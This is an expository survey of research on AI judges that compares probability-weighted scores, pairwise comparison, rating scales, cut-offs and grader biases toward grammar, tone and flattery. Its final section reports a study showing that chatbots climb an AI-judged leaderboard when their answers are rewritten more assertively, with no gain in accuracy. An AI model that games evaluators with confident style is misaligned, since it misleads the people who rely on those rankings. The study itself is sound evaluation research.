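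Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this with four AI judges on two sets of answer pairs in which people had labelled the better answer. The sets were RewardBench, with 2,985 pairs, and the 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human graders were unanimous. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method got right, counting a tie as half right, for GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models gave their absolute scores without writing out any reasoning first.

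| Method | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama, RewardBench | Llama, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 84.0 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| Probability-weighted score | 88.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| Comparison, no reasoning | 89.7 | 85.6 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| Comparison after reasoning | 88.4 | 86.3 | 68.9 | 76.2 |

For GPT-4o, weighting closed about 70% of the gap between absolute scoring and comparison without reasoning on RewardBench, and about half on MT-Bench. For Llama, weighted scores beat comparison on both benchmarks. Small judges' comparisons were unreliable because their verdicts often changed with the order of the answers.

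Breaking ties accounted for 3.7 of the 4 points gained. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the weighted scores got 72% of those right, where a coin flip would get 50%. On the other pairs, the two kinds of score were about equally accurate.

Weighting also performs well against pairwise comparison outside AI evaluation. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five openly available models grade political texts on three qualities: fear of immigration, the negativity of campaign advertisements and grandstanding in Congress. They checked the results against Bradley-Terry scores fitted to human comparisons. With five graded examples in the prompt, weighted scores from the largest Qwen model had rank correlations of 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 with the human scores. The same model's comparisons had correlations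 of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56.

The weighted scores were less accurate about how far apart the texts were. On grandstanding, their typical error was 0.29 on a scale of 0 to 1, against 0.19 for pairwise comparisons. That test may favour comparisons, though, because the human scores also came from a Bradley-Terry fit.

The method needs a judge that is somewhat unsure, and reasoning tends to remove that doubt. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o explained itself before scoring, the spread of its probabilities on RewardBench shrank from 10.3% of the scale to 3.9%. Once the model has written a verdict, it puts almost all the probability on one number. Some models are overconfident even without reasoning. In Licht and colleagues' tests, weighting barely changed the scores of Llama-3.3-70B, which stayed bunched on a few values.

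The other limit is that companies selling access to closed models often reveal only a few of these probabilities, or none. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, they could see probabilities for only its 20 most likely words. In most of their tests, at least one of the nine possible scores was missing from those 20 words for more than 90% of texts.

### Longer scales

Lengthening the scale may not reduce ties, because judges may leave the extra points unused. GPT-5 used only 20 of 101 possible values. When Wang and colleagues lengthened their scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of RewardBench pairs instead of 17%, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. The longer scale did help when the researchers rounded the weighted score to the nearest whole number. Ties then fell from 16% to 3%, because the finer scale kept differences that rounding to 9 points had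 erased.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested which rating scale brings AI judges' scores closest to people's. Twelve graduate students and six AI judges scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, on subjects from sentence similarity to moral choices. The researchers compared the average human and AI scores with a measure of agreement that equals 1 only if the scores match in level as well as order.

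Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The ranking of the scales varied by task. Agreement was highest on 0–100 for sentence similarity (0.928 against 0.905 for 0–5) and on 0–10 for MT-Bench's open-ended questions (0.570 against 0.517). Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

These results are a weak reason to choose a short scale for picking the best answer. Graders could use fractions on all three scales, so 0–5 was not necessarily coarser than 0–100. And agreement across 150 very different items is the kind of overall measure that made GPT-5's scores look better than they were. Li and colleagues give a good reason not to mix scales, though. On MT-Bench, Mistral-7B's scores for the same answers on different scales agreed at only 0.479, even after the researchers converted them to a common range.

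### When only the cut-off is wrong

To pick a winner, a judge must separate the best answers from one another, but deciding which pieces of work pass takes only a score and a cut-off. Absolute scores can be much easier to fix for pass/fail decisions, as the October 2026 study *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* shows with papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference.

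GPT-4o-mini read the titles and abstracts of 232 submissions that the researchers chose to cover the full range of reviewers' scores. It rated each paper from 1 to 10 and, separately, compared pairs of papers. The researchers turned the comparisons into Elo ratings and rescaled them so that the lowest was 1 and the highest 10. Both methods ordered the papers about equally well, with rank correlations with the reviewers' average scores of 0.422 for direct ratings and 0.410 for Elo.

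The researchers then counted a score of 6 or more as an acceptance, for both the reviewers and the AI. Of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, direct rating rejected only 4.3%, while Elo rejected 66.4%. Elo's large advantage here depends partly on the cut-off, because 97% of the direct ratings were between 6 and 8, so a cut-off of 6 accepted almost all of the papers.

The researchers ran a control on the full set of submissions to separate the order of the scores from their position on the scale. Excluding withdrawn papers, there were 8,655 submissions, and reviewers had scored 59.5% of them below 6. For each method, the researchers moved the cut-off until the share of papers rejected was as close as possible to this base rate, then measured agreement with the reviewers again. For direct rating, now an average of three ratings per paper, the cut-off moved from 6 to 7.67. Moving a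 cut-off doesn't change the order of the papers, so any improvement in agreement must come from correcting for where the scores sit on the scale.

The table shows the results. Kappa measures agreement on which papers to accept and reject, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Cut-off | Share of below-6 papers rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 6 | 0.5% | 0.004 |
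| Direct rating | Matched to base rate | 66.9% | 0.112 |
| Elo | 6 | 61.4% | 0.076 |
| Elo | Matched to base rate | 62.7% | 0.079 |

With its own cut-off, direct rating went from useless to slightly but statistically significantly better than Elo. Elo barely changed because its scores already suited the original cut-off. This was partly due to the stretching, which fixes the ends of the scale at 1 and 10 and so tends to pull the average towards the middle, regardless of the quality of the comparisons. Stretching would have moved the direct ratings too, but the researchers didn't apply it to them.

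Direct rating also took fewer model calls, 3 per paper against Elo's 12.5. When the researchers gave both methods five calls per paper on the 232-paper sample, the average of five direct ratings had a rank correlation of 0.482 with the reviewers' scores, against Elo's 0.410. But at the original cut-off of 6, the averaged ratings were no more useful than a single rating, because averaging removes noise without lowering the scores.

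The control uses the true rejection rate, which a conference would have to estimate in advance, though past years would probably give a fair idea of it. More seriously, neither method was good enough to use. After recalibration, direct rating was right 57.7% of the time, while rejecting every paper would have been right 59.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is also an old and weak model by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers updated the Elo ratings one comparison at a time instead of fitting all the results together. A stronger judge and a better fit might give comparison a real advantage in ordering papers.

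Recalibration doesn't break ties either. On the 232-paper sample, direct rating used only five distinct values, and 87 papers shared the highest, so there was no way to pick a top 20 from the scores alone. Elo ratings did produce a top 20, but it wasn't especially good. Reviewers had scored 55% of its papers at 6 or above, compared with an expected rate of about 61% for 20 papers drawn at random from the 87 tied papers. That difference means little with only 20 papers, but the result does show that a ranking without ties can make finer distinctions than the judge's knowledge justifies.

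The study also tested a method between the two, in which GPT-4o-mini saw five papers at once and gave each a score from 1 to 10. As with the speech listeners who heard only the best systems, the scores depended on what else was in the group. Only 68% fell between 6 and 8, compared with 97% when the model saw one paper at a time. The group scores were no better at matching reviewers (0.388), but they correlated more strongly with later citations than those of any other AI method. On 126 papers with citation data, the correlation was 0.380, against 0.308 for Elo, 0.238 for direct rating and 0.568 for the reviewers' own scores. Group scoring also has a position bias, since papers listed earlier in the prompt tended to score higher.

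### Order from comparisons, level from ratings

If comparisons are better at ordering items and ratings are better at showing how good each item is, an evaluator can collect both and combine them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of landscapes, figures, and flowers and birds. Five experts per category judged the paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. For each quality, they rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 and compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs, with ties allowed. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

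The experts agreed more closely when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Their average Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. Agreement was higher with comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The basic test favours comparison, because each expert's ranking drew on about 24 comparisons per painting but only one rating. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced closer agreement when they equalized the number of judgments.

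To combine the two, the researchers first picked out paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, at different levels of the scale. These served as anchors. The researchers then calculated Elo ratings from the comparisons, going through all the results repeatedly. After each pass, they moved every anchor part of the way towards the Elo level that matched its average expert rating:

new Elo = old Elo + α × (target Elo − old Elo)

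The constant α sets how strongly the ratings pull on the result. Finally, they converted Elo to the experts' 1–5 scale with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(a × Elo + b))

where a and b are the values that best fit the anchors. A painting without an anchor rating gets its position from its comparisons, and the anchors determine what that position means on the 1–5 scale.

The curve again crowds some scores together near the top of the scale. If a is 0.01 and b is 0, a rise in Elo from 0 to 100 adds 0.92 to the score, while a rise from 300 to 400 adds only 0.12. The decimals preserve the order of the answers, but rounding the scores to whole numbers will lose it again.

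As a check, the researchers built a second set of scores with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties, using the same anchors. The two sets had a rank correlation of 0.995 and differed by 0.157 points on average. Without anchors, the average difference rose to 0.282. The choice of ranking formula therefore hardly matters once the anchors are in place. The agreement between the two sets doesn't show that the scores are correct, since both used the same comparisons and anchors, and there is no independent measure of a painting's quality.

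Zhao and colleagues then used a similar method to train an AI judge without human labels. Qwen3-VL-8B compared 50 paintings with one another, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings. The model then compared each of roughly 3,000 other paintings with ten of those 50, which gave every painting an estimated score from 1 to 5. The researchers trained the same model on these scores so that it could rate a painting directly, without comparisons.

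Training raised the model's average rank correlation with the experts' combined scores from 0.504 to 0.709. Training on the model's own absolute ratings reached only 0.557, and training on simple majority votes from its comparisons reached 0.628. The trained model's correlation with the plain average of the experts' ratings was lower, at 0.621. Some of that drop is probably due to noise in the ratings, but some may be because the experts' combined scores were built in much the same way as the scores the model trained on.

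## Grammar slips and factual errors: a test with deliberately flawed answers

A grader who breaks a tie between two answers may be reacting to a factual error or only to a spelling mistake. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) produced answers with known flaws and had people and AI models compare them to see which flaws the judges penalized most. The work first appeared as a preprint in July 2023, and its AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1, are now several generations old.

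### Twelve kinds of answer

Wu and Aji used 40 general questions that most people could follow, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote all the answers. Some were correct and well written, and others contained one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while major errors included false facts and bad advice.

GPT-4 also wrote factually correct answers in the style of English learners. The "advanced learner" made a few spelling and grammar mistakes, and the "intermediate learner" made at least five serious ones. Each of these six kinds of answer had a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. Wu and Aji read every answer and edited those that lacked the intended flaw.

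The flaws were obvious. On stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The intermediate learner's answer gave sensible advice in phrases such as "get with plenty sleep".

Comparing every pair of the 12 kinds of answer on every question, in both orders, took 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk each covered the full set, with the crowd workers counted as one group. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji started each Elo rating at 1,000, updated the ratings after each comparison, and averaged the results over 10,000 random orders so that the sequence wouldn't affect them.

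### Which flaws cost the most

The table shows the Elo ratings for the long answers and for the short correct one.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
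| Advanced learner's English | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Intermediate learner's English | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Wu and Aji conclude that graders rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. For the AI judges, this was true in some comparisons. GPT-4 and Claude-1 both rated the answer with several minor factual errors above a short correct answer, and the answer with several major factual errors above a correct one written in an intermediate learner's English. GPT-4's 90-point gap in the second comparison means it would be expected to choose the answer with major errors about 63% of the time. But both judges rated the short correct answer well above the long one with major errors.

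The experts had the opposite priorities. Their ratings imply they would choose the intermediate learner's answer over the one with major factual errors about 78% of the time. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so gaps under about 100 points in their column could easily be chance, but this gap is 216 points.

Crowd workers mostly cared about length. They rated the answer with major errors 55 points above the short correct one and 10 points above the intermediate learner's, though the 10-point difference is too small to be meaningful. They agreed with the experts barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.08).

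Elo gaps from different graders aren't directly comparable, so it is safer to compare flaws within one grader's column. In GPT-4's ratings, the answer in an intermediate learner's English was 711 points below the correct answer, and the one with major factual errors was 621 points below. In the experts' ratings, those gaps were 54 and 270 points.

The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of irrelevant features. A short answer contains less information, so preferring a longer one isn't necessarily a mistake. GPT-4 also wrote each answer from scratch instead of adding mistakes to a correct one, so the learners' answers may have been simpler in content as well as worse in grammar. Because Wu and Aji collected no absolute scores, their results don't show whether graders penalize bad grammar more when they compare answers than when they score them.

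### How a slip becomes a rating gap

Take the invented grader from earlier, whose readings have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose two answers both have a true quality of 5.6, but one contains a grammar slip that lowers its perceived quality by 0.2. In a direct comparison, the difference between the two readings averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the clean answer wins about 61% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 79 Elo points, close to the 76-point gap between the correct answer and the intermediate learner's among crowd workers.

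On a scale of whole numbers capped at 5, the clean answer scores below 5 about 1.4% of the time and the other about 3.6%. The mean scores are 4.99 and 4.96, a difference of about 0.02 before rounding. The saturated scale hides nine-tenths of the bias, just as it hid most of the real 0.4 gap between systems A and B.

The grader's bias is also present in absolute scoring, but the cap reduces its effect on the scores. If the grader judged the same two answers to have qualities of 3.6 and 3.4, far from the cap, their mean scores would differ by the full 0.2. Moving from a saturated scale to comparison restores the grader's sensitivity to everything, including features that shouldn't count.

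A grammar slip can also reverse the order of two close answers. If the answer with the slip has a true quality of 5.6 and the clean answer 5.5, the grader perceives them as 5.4 and 5.5. The clean answer then wins about 56% of comparisons and leads by about 39 Elo points, even though it is worse.

Collecting more judgments makes this error more convincing. By the standard used earlier for detecting a gap, about 160 comparisons are enough to establish that the clean answer is "better" than its equally good rival, while the capped scale requires about 780 scores for each answer. A more consistent grader makes the error larger. Halving the noise to 0.25 while leaving the penalty for the slip at 0.2 raises the clean answer's lead from 79 to 159 Elo points.

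Allowing ties can't separate a small real difference from a small irrelevant one if the grader applies the tie rule to its overall impression. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, in a prompt that tells an AI judge to call a tie if two answers are similarly fluent and to ignore tiny differences. In the example, suppose the grader calls a tie whenever its two readings are within 0.5 of each other. About half of the comparisons now tie, and the lead that comes from the slip falls from 79 points to 61, but the real gap between systems A and B shrinks by about the same proportion, from 159 points to 124.

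### Absolute ratings have the same weakness

People who give absolute scores also undervalue accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, from 1 to 5. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

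Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the request lowered it much less. The results don't show how grammar compares, because fewer than 1% of the texts had fluency errors.

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They instructed AI models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

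The raters scored each text separately but saw two at a time, so this wasn't a pure case of absolute scoring. Still, it shows that asking for a number instead of a choice doesn't make people check facts. Asking specifically about accuracy isn't always enough either, since the workers who missed the errors were looking for them. The models in the study, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, are as dated as Wu and Aji's.

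Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, attribute such mistakes to the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the judgment of particular qualities, so text that is easy to read feels true. They found that 9 of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used rating scales based on the reader's perception to assess whether AI output was factually correct or complete. They recommend splitting a text into individual facts and checking each one, which reduces the influence of the overall impression.

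### When grammar should count

Whether a preference for good grammar is a bias depends on what the grader is supposed to assess. Grammar counts in a translation because the client needs sentences fit to publish. It shouldn't count in a fact check unless a mistake changes the meaning. Accidentally leaving out "not", for example, can be a serious factual error.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, make the same distinction for school and university tests. Spelling and sentence structure are part of what a language test measures, but they are irrelevant in a situational judgment test, where students explain how they would handle, say, a quarrel between the leaders of a group project.

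By this standard, GPT-4's treatment of the intermediate learner looks like a real bias. Wu and Aji's prompt told the AI judges to assess helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, but not language. Broken English can make an answer less helpful, but it is hard to see how it could do more damage than several pieces of false advice. The human graders' preferences are harder to classify, because the graders had to select the better answer overall, and a reader may reasonably consider a well-written answer better than a badly written one.

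A grader might also use grammar as a clue to factual accuracy. Someone who can't check a claim might reasonably trust a carefully written text more, since careless writers may be careless with facts too. That inference is much weaker for text written by AI models, which can state falsehoods in perfect English. Wu and Aji's factually wrong answers were fluent and their ungrammatical answers were correct, so a grader who relied on grammar would do badly on their test.

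An evaluator therefore has to decide which features are relevant before looking at the ratings. When graders give only a single overall verdict, the evaluator can't tell whether an Elo gap of 79 points came from grammar or accuracy.

### Separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language

Wu and Aji's remedy is to ask which answer is better on accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, and to calculate an Elo rating for each. They call this the Multi-Elo Rating System and tested it with crowd workers, experts and GPT-4 as judges. With GPT-4, they tried both a separate prompt for each criterion and a single prompt covering all three.

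The table compares GPT-4's original overall ratings with the ratings for accuracy alone.

| Answer | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy, separate prompt | GPT-4, accuracy, combined prompt | Experts, accuracy | Crowd workers, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1200 | 1284 | 1180 | 1056 |
| One minor factual error | 1415 | 1120 | 1221 | 1090 | 1026 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1206 | 993 | 1054 | 1044 | 1036 |
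| Several major factual errors | 861 | 794 | 805 | 963 | 1030 |
| Advanced learner's English | 1213 | 1139 | 1178 | 1121 | 1028 |
| Intermediate learner's English | 771 | 1018 | 911 | 1076 | 1015 |
| Correct but short | 1096 | 1158 | 1146 | 1040 | 963 |

The separate prompt worked well for GPT-4. The intermediate learner's answer went from 90 points below the one with major factual errors to 224 points above it, and the short correct answer rose from fifth to second among these seven. GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the factual errors but gave them too little weight in its overall verdicts.

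The experts' accuracy ratings were much like their overall ratings, because they had already put facts first. Separating the criteria doesn't help if graders don't check the facts. Crowd workers still rated the answer with major errors above the short correct one for accuracy, and only 26 points below the long correct one.

Grammar affected GPT-4's accuracy ratings even when accuracy had a separate prompt. The intermediate learner's answer had no factual errors, but its accuracy rating was 182 points below the correct answer's. With the combined prompt, the gap grew to 373 points, and the learner's answer was rated below the one with several minor factual errors. This looks like a halo effect, which is a good reason to ask about one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments as its primary method for the same reason.

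AI judges may be no worse than people in this respect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined 12 AI essay graders by measuring the correlation that remained between scores for different traits after adjusting for genuine links between the traits. This correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges and averaged 0.26, about the same as in the human comparison group with the stronger halo. The paper treats the comparison with people as unresolved.

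Separate ratings leave open how much each criterion should count, and simply averaging them can again put an answer with false advice ahead of a more accurate one. GPT-4's ratings for the answer with major errors were 794 for accuracy, 926 for helpfulness and 995 for language, an average of 905. The intermediate learner's were 1018, 908 and 560, an average of 829. Accuracy would need more than twice the weight of each of the other criteria for the learner's answer to rank higher. For a task where facts are essential, it would be better to require a minimum standard of accuracy, which needs an absolute check, and compare only the answers that pass.

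Researchers still use the general approach of scoring each quality separately, although the models that Wu and Aji tested are outdated. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, fits separate Bradley-Terry scores for the logic, rhetoric and dialectic of arguments. Chatbot Arena instead collects overall preferences for its public ranking and corrects for style statistically.

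### Grammar and newer graders

Several tests from 2026 measure how newer AI graders react to poor language, though they don't repeat Wu and Aji's choice between bad grammar and false facts. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 correct answers to questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made versions with grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing, keeping the content the same. Two open models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored every version from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalize grammar, spelling or style.

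Llama still deducted 0.60 points from essays with grammar errors, and Qwen deducted 0.30. The deductions for informal language were larger, at 1.90 points for Llama and 1.20 for Qwen. In mathematics, Llama's average penalty for grammar errors was exactly zero.

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that AI models grade objective subjects fairly, whatever the writing style. That may be true, but both models gave nearly perfect scores to most of the mathematics answers, and a saturated scale would hide a small bias. Having the models compare the clean and flawed versions directly would help reveal such a bias. If a model picked the clean version of a correct solution well over half the time, the zero difference in its scores would be a product of the scale.

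*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a separate work with a nearly identical title, provides better evidence that stronger models can ignore some features of language. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each of 504 ICLR submissions twice, once with wording typical of native English writers and once with wording typical of non-native writers. Neither version had grammar errors. Six AI reviewers then scored the versions from 1 to 10.

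None of the six showed a statistically significant preference. GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same score on 69% of papers, and preferred the native version on 17% and the non-native one on 14%. Both versions averaged 3.6, so a ceiling can't explain the result. The model could also notice the difference in wording. When the researchers told it to give substantial weight to linguistic style, it favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one.

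All six reviewers did, however, give higher scores to confidently worded versions than to cautious ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher on 40% of papers and lower on only 6%. A reviewer that resists one irrelevant feature may therefore still be swayed by another.

The papers in that test were all in polished English, and real learners' writing may be rated more harshly. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), native speakers and six AI models rated emails by learners of Japanese and versions rewritten by native speakers. Both the people and the models marked the learners down most for fluency, which is fair if fluency is the criterion. But they also rated the learners as less competent and less warm, even though the content was the same.

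Typing errors seem to cause fewer problems for strong models than for weak ones. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges a passage and a question that invited a stereotype, then asked whether the passage supported one of two people as the answer or neither. Typing errors in about 30% of the words changed 10.7% of decisions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, but only 1.7% by GPT-5.4 and 1.2% by Gemma-4-12B, a small model from 2026. This tests whether a judge still understands the text, not whether it judges the writer more harshly.

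The design of the grading system also matters. Walsh and Ivan's scorer for situational judgment tests uses GPT-5 models to detect specific behaviours in an answer, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. A simple statistical model then turns those findings into a score from 1 to 5. When the researchers randomly altered 30% of the characters in 545 answers, which made them barely legible to a person, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. At 50%, it fell to 1.70. The GPT-5 models are never asked for an overall impression, so bad spelling has little influence until it stops them from finding the behaviours.

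## Confident tone, wordiness and flattery: the same answers graded both ways

Wu and Aji's graders only compared answers. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had the same AI judges grade the same answers by both methods. They tested three irrelevant features (an assertive tone, wordiness and flattery) and conclude that these easily sway comparisons but have little effect on absolute scores. Their figures show a large difference, though some of it may arise because the judges gave most answers the same score.

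### Changing the tone and keeping the content

One test uses answers whose quality a computer program can check. The researchers assembled 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions. One prompt asks how to pay taxes and requires exactly three paragraphs, bullet points in one of them, and three keywords. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all the instructions, then made versions that were more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges had to assess only how well an answer followed the instructions, and their prompts told them to ignore length. If every version follows the instructions equally well, the judges should call any pair a tie.

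The other test uses MT-Bench, whose open-ended questions mostly have no checkable answer. A judge first graded two answers from different chatbots. OpenAI's o3-mini, instructed to keep the facts unchanged, including any errors, then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles. In one arithmetic problem, a plain statement that there were 15 people became "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus". The judge graded the pair again, and the researchers counted a flip if it now preferred the rewritten answer. They didn't need to know which answer was better, because they were only measuring whether the new style changed the verdict.

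The four judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two were Llama models from Meta and two were Qwen models from Alibaba. The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. For comparisons, the researchers combined each judge's probabilities for A, B and a tie across both orders of the answers. For absolute scores, they used a probability-weighted score from 1 to 7.

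The table shows how often verdicts flipped on MT-Bench, averaged over the three styles, and how often the judges tied answers of equal quality in the formatting test.

| Judge | Flips, absolute | Flips, comparison | Ties, absolute | Ties, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
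| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison and 9% under absolute scoring. The large judges were no more consistent than the small ones. The judges could call a tie in the comparisons but almost never did, even though a tie was the right answer.

Tone may not have caused all the flips. Across the four judges, the average flip rates under pairwise comparison were 35.5% for assertiveness, 35.2% for wordiness and 34.9% for flattery, which are surprisingly similar for such different changes. Some of the MT-Bench answers came from weak early chatbots such as LLaMA-13B, so o3-mini may have improved more than their tone. The study doesn't include a control in which o3-mini reworded the losing answer in a neutral style, so we can't tell how many flips came from rewriting alone.

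Verdicts on close pairs also change for trivial reasons. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's majority verdict. Rewording the judge's prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Tripathi and colleagues avoided the randomness of repeated runs by reading the probabilities directly, but their judges could still have been sensitive to small changes of wording. That sensitivity probably explains some of the 35% of pairwise verdicts that flipped, but it doesn't explain why the same kinds of rewrite flipped only 9% under absolute scoring.

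### Robust or just insensitive?

A judge that gave every answer a 6 would be useless as a grader, but it would get a perfect result on both tests because it would never flip and would tie every pair of equal answers.

A less extreme version of this could happen with the invented grader from earlier, whose readings have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose two answers have true qualities of 5.6 and 5.2, and an assertive rewrite raises the perceived quality of the worse one to 5.8. In a direct comparison, the rewritten answer wins about 61% of the time. On a scale of whole numbers capped at 5, it gets the higher score only about 1.4% of the time, because that requires the better answer to get a 4. If both answers were two points worse, well below the cap, the rewritten one would get the higher score about 35% of the time.

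The way the study counts flips makes this problem worse. A rewrite counts as a flip only if the losing answer then wins, not if it ties. The paper also doesn't explain what happened to pairs whose absolute scores were tied from the start, which had no losing answer to rewrite. If, for illustration, 60% of pairs had been tied and had stayed in the total, a flip rate of 9% would mean that more than a fifth of the pairs that could flip did. GPT-5 tied close to 60% of pairs in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, and there were real differences between the answers in many of those pairs.

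Probability-weighted scores have decimals, so two different answers should almost never get identical scores. The tie rates of 85% to 93% suggest that the researchers rounded the scores or used the most likely number instead, but the paper defines a tie only as identical scores and gives no rounding rule.

Some of the ties may not have been correct. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether the Arctic is very cold for most of the year, and the answer must not contain the words "yes" or "no". The assertive version calls the region "no place for the faint of heart" and later uses "no" again. The original answer avoids the word, so it is better by the test's criterion, and a judge that ties the two has missed an error. One example can't show how common such errors were, but it does mean that a high tie rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment.

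### Answers that break the instructions

A third test, in which one answer really is better, provides the best evidence against the objection. For each formatting prompt, the researchers produced one answer that followed all three instructions, others that broke one, two or three of them, and assertive versions of the faulty answers. The two larger judges graded each faulty answer against the good one. The researchers counted a verdict as correct only if it favored the good answer, so a judge that rated every pair equal would have scored zero.

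When the tone was unchanged, both methods usually identified the better answer, especially when the other answer broke several instructions. When the faulty answer was assertive, pairwise comparison became much less accurate, particularly if that answer broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of absolute scoring hardly changed.

The result rules out the extreme version of the objection, that judges can't tell the answers apart, because such judges couldn't have found the better one. It also shows that comparing answers can make a judge overlook an error it would have penalized when scoring the answer separately. This is a strong argument for using absolute scoring to check whether an answer follows explicit rules.

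It is much weaker evidence about saturated scales. A broken formatting rule is an obvious reason to deduct a point or two from 7, so the faulty answers had room to score lower. Teams usually turn to comparison when both answers follow the instructions and one is slightly more insightful or better explained. If both would get a 7, a judge's ability to spot a missing keyword is little evidence that the judge could tell them apart.

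The assertive answers differed from the plain ones in more than tone. In the paper's example, an advertisement had to contain the word "innovative". The plain answer written to break two instructions contains the word, but its assertive counterpart doesn't. If the assertive versions tended to break more instructions, they should have been easier to reject, which would make the failure of pairwise comparison look worse.

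### Raising a model's rank by changing its tone

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use tone to climb a leaderboard. They ranked the six chatbots in MT-Bench by Elo rating twice, once from the judges' pairwise comparisons and once from absolute scores, counting the higher-scored answer in each pair as the winner. They then had a GPT-3.5 model rewrite the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots in a more assertive tone and repeated the grading.

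The three chatbots ranked lowest under pairwise comparison, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, all rose considerably. The changes were smaller under absolute scoring. A developer could get the same rise under comparison by training a model to sound confident, without making it more accurate. Style barely affects other rankings that are checked against known right answers.

However, the absolute ranking looks strange even before the rewriting. It placed GPT-4, easily the strongest of the six chatbots, in the bottom three with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, below Alpaca-13B, a small chatbot from early 2023. The judge may have given so many answers the same score that the order of the models was largely accidental.

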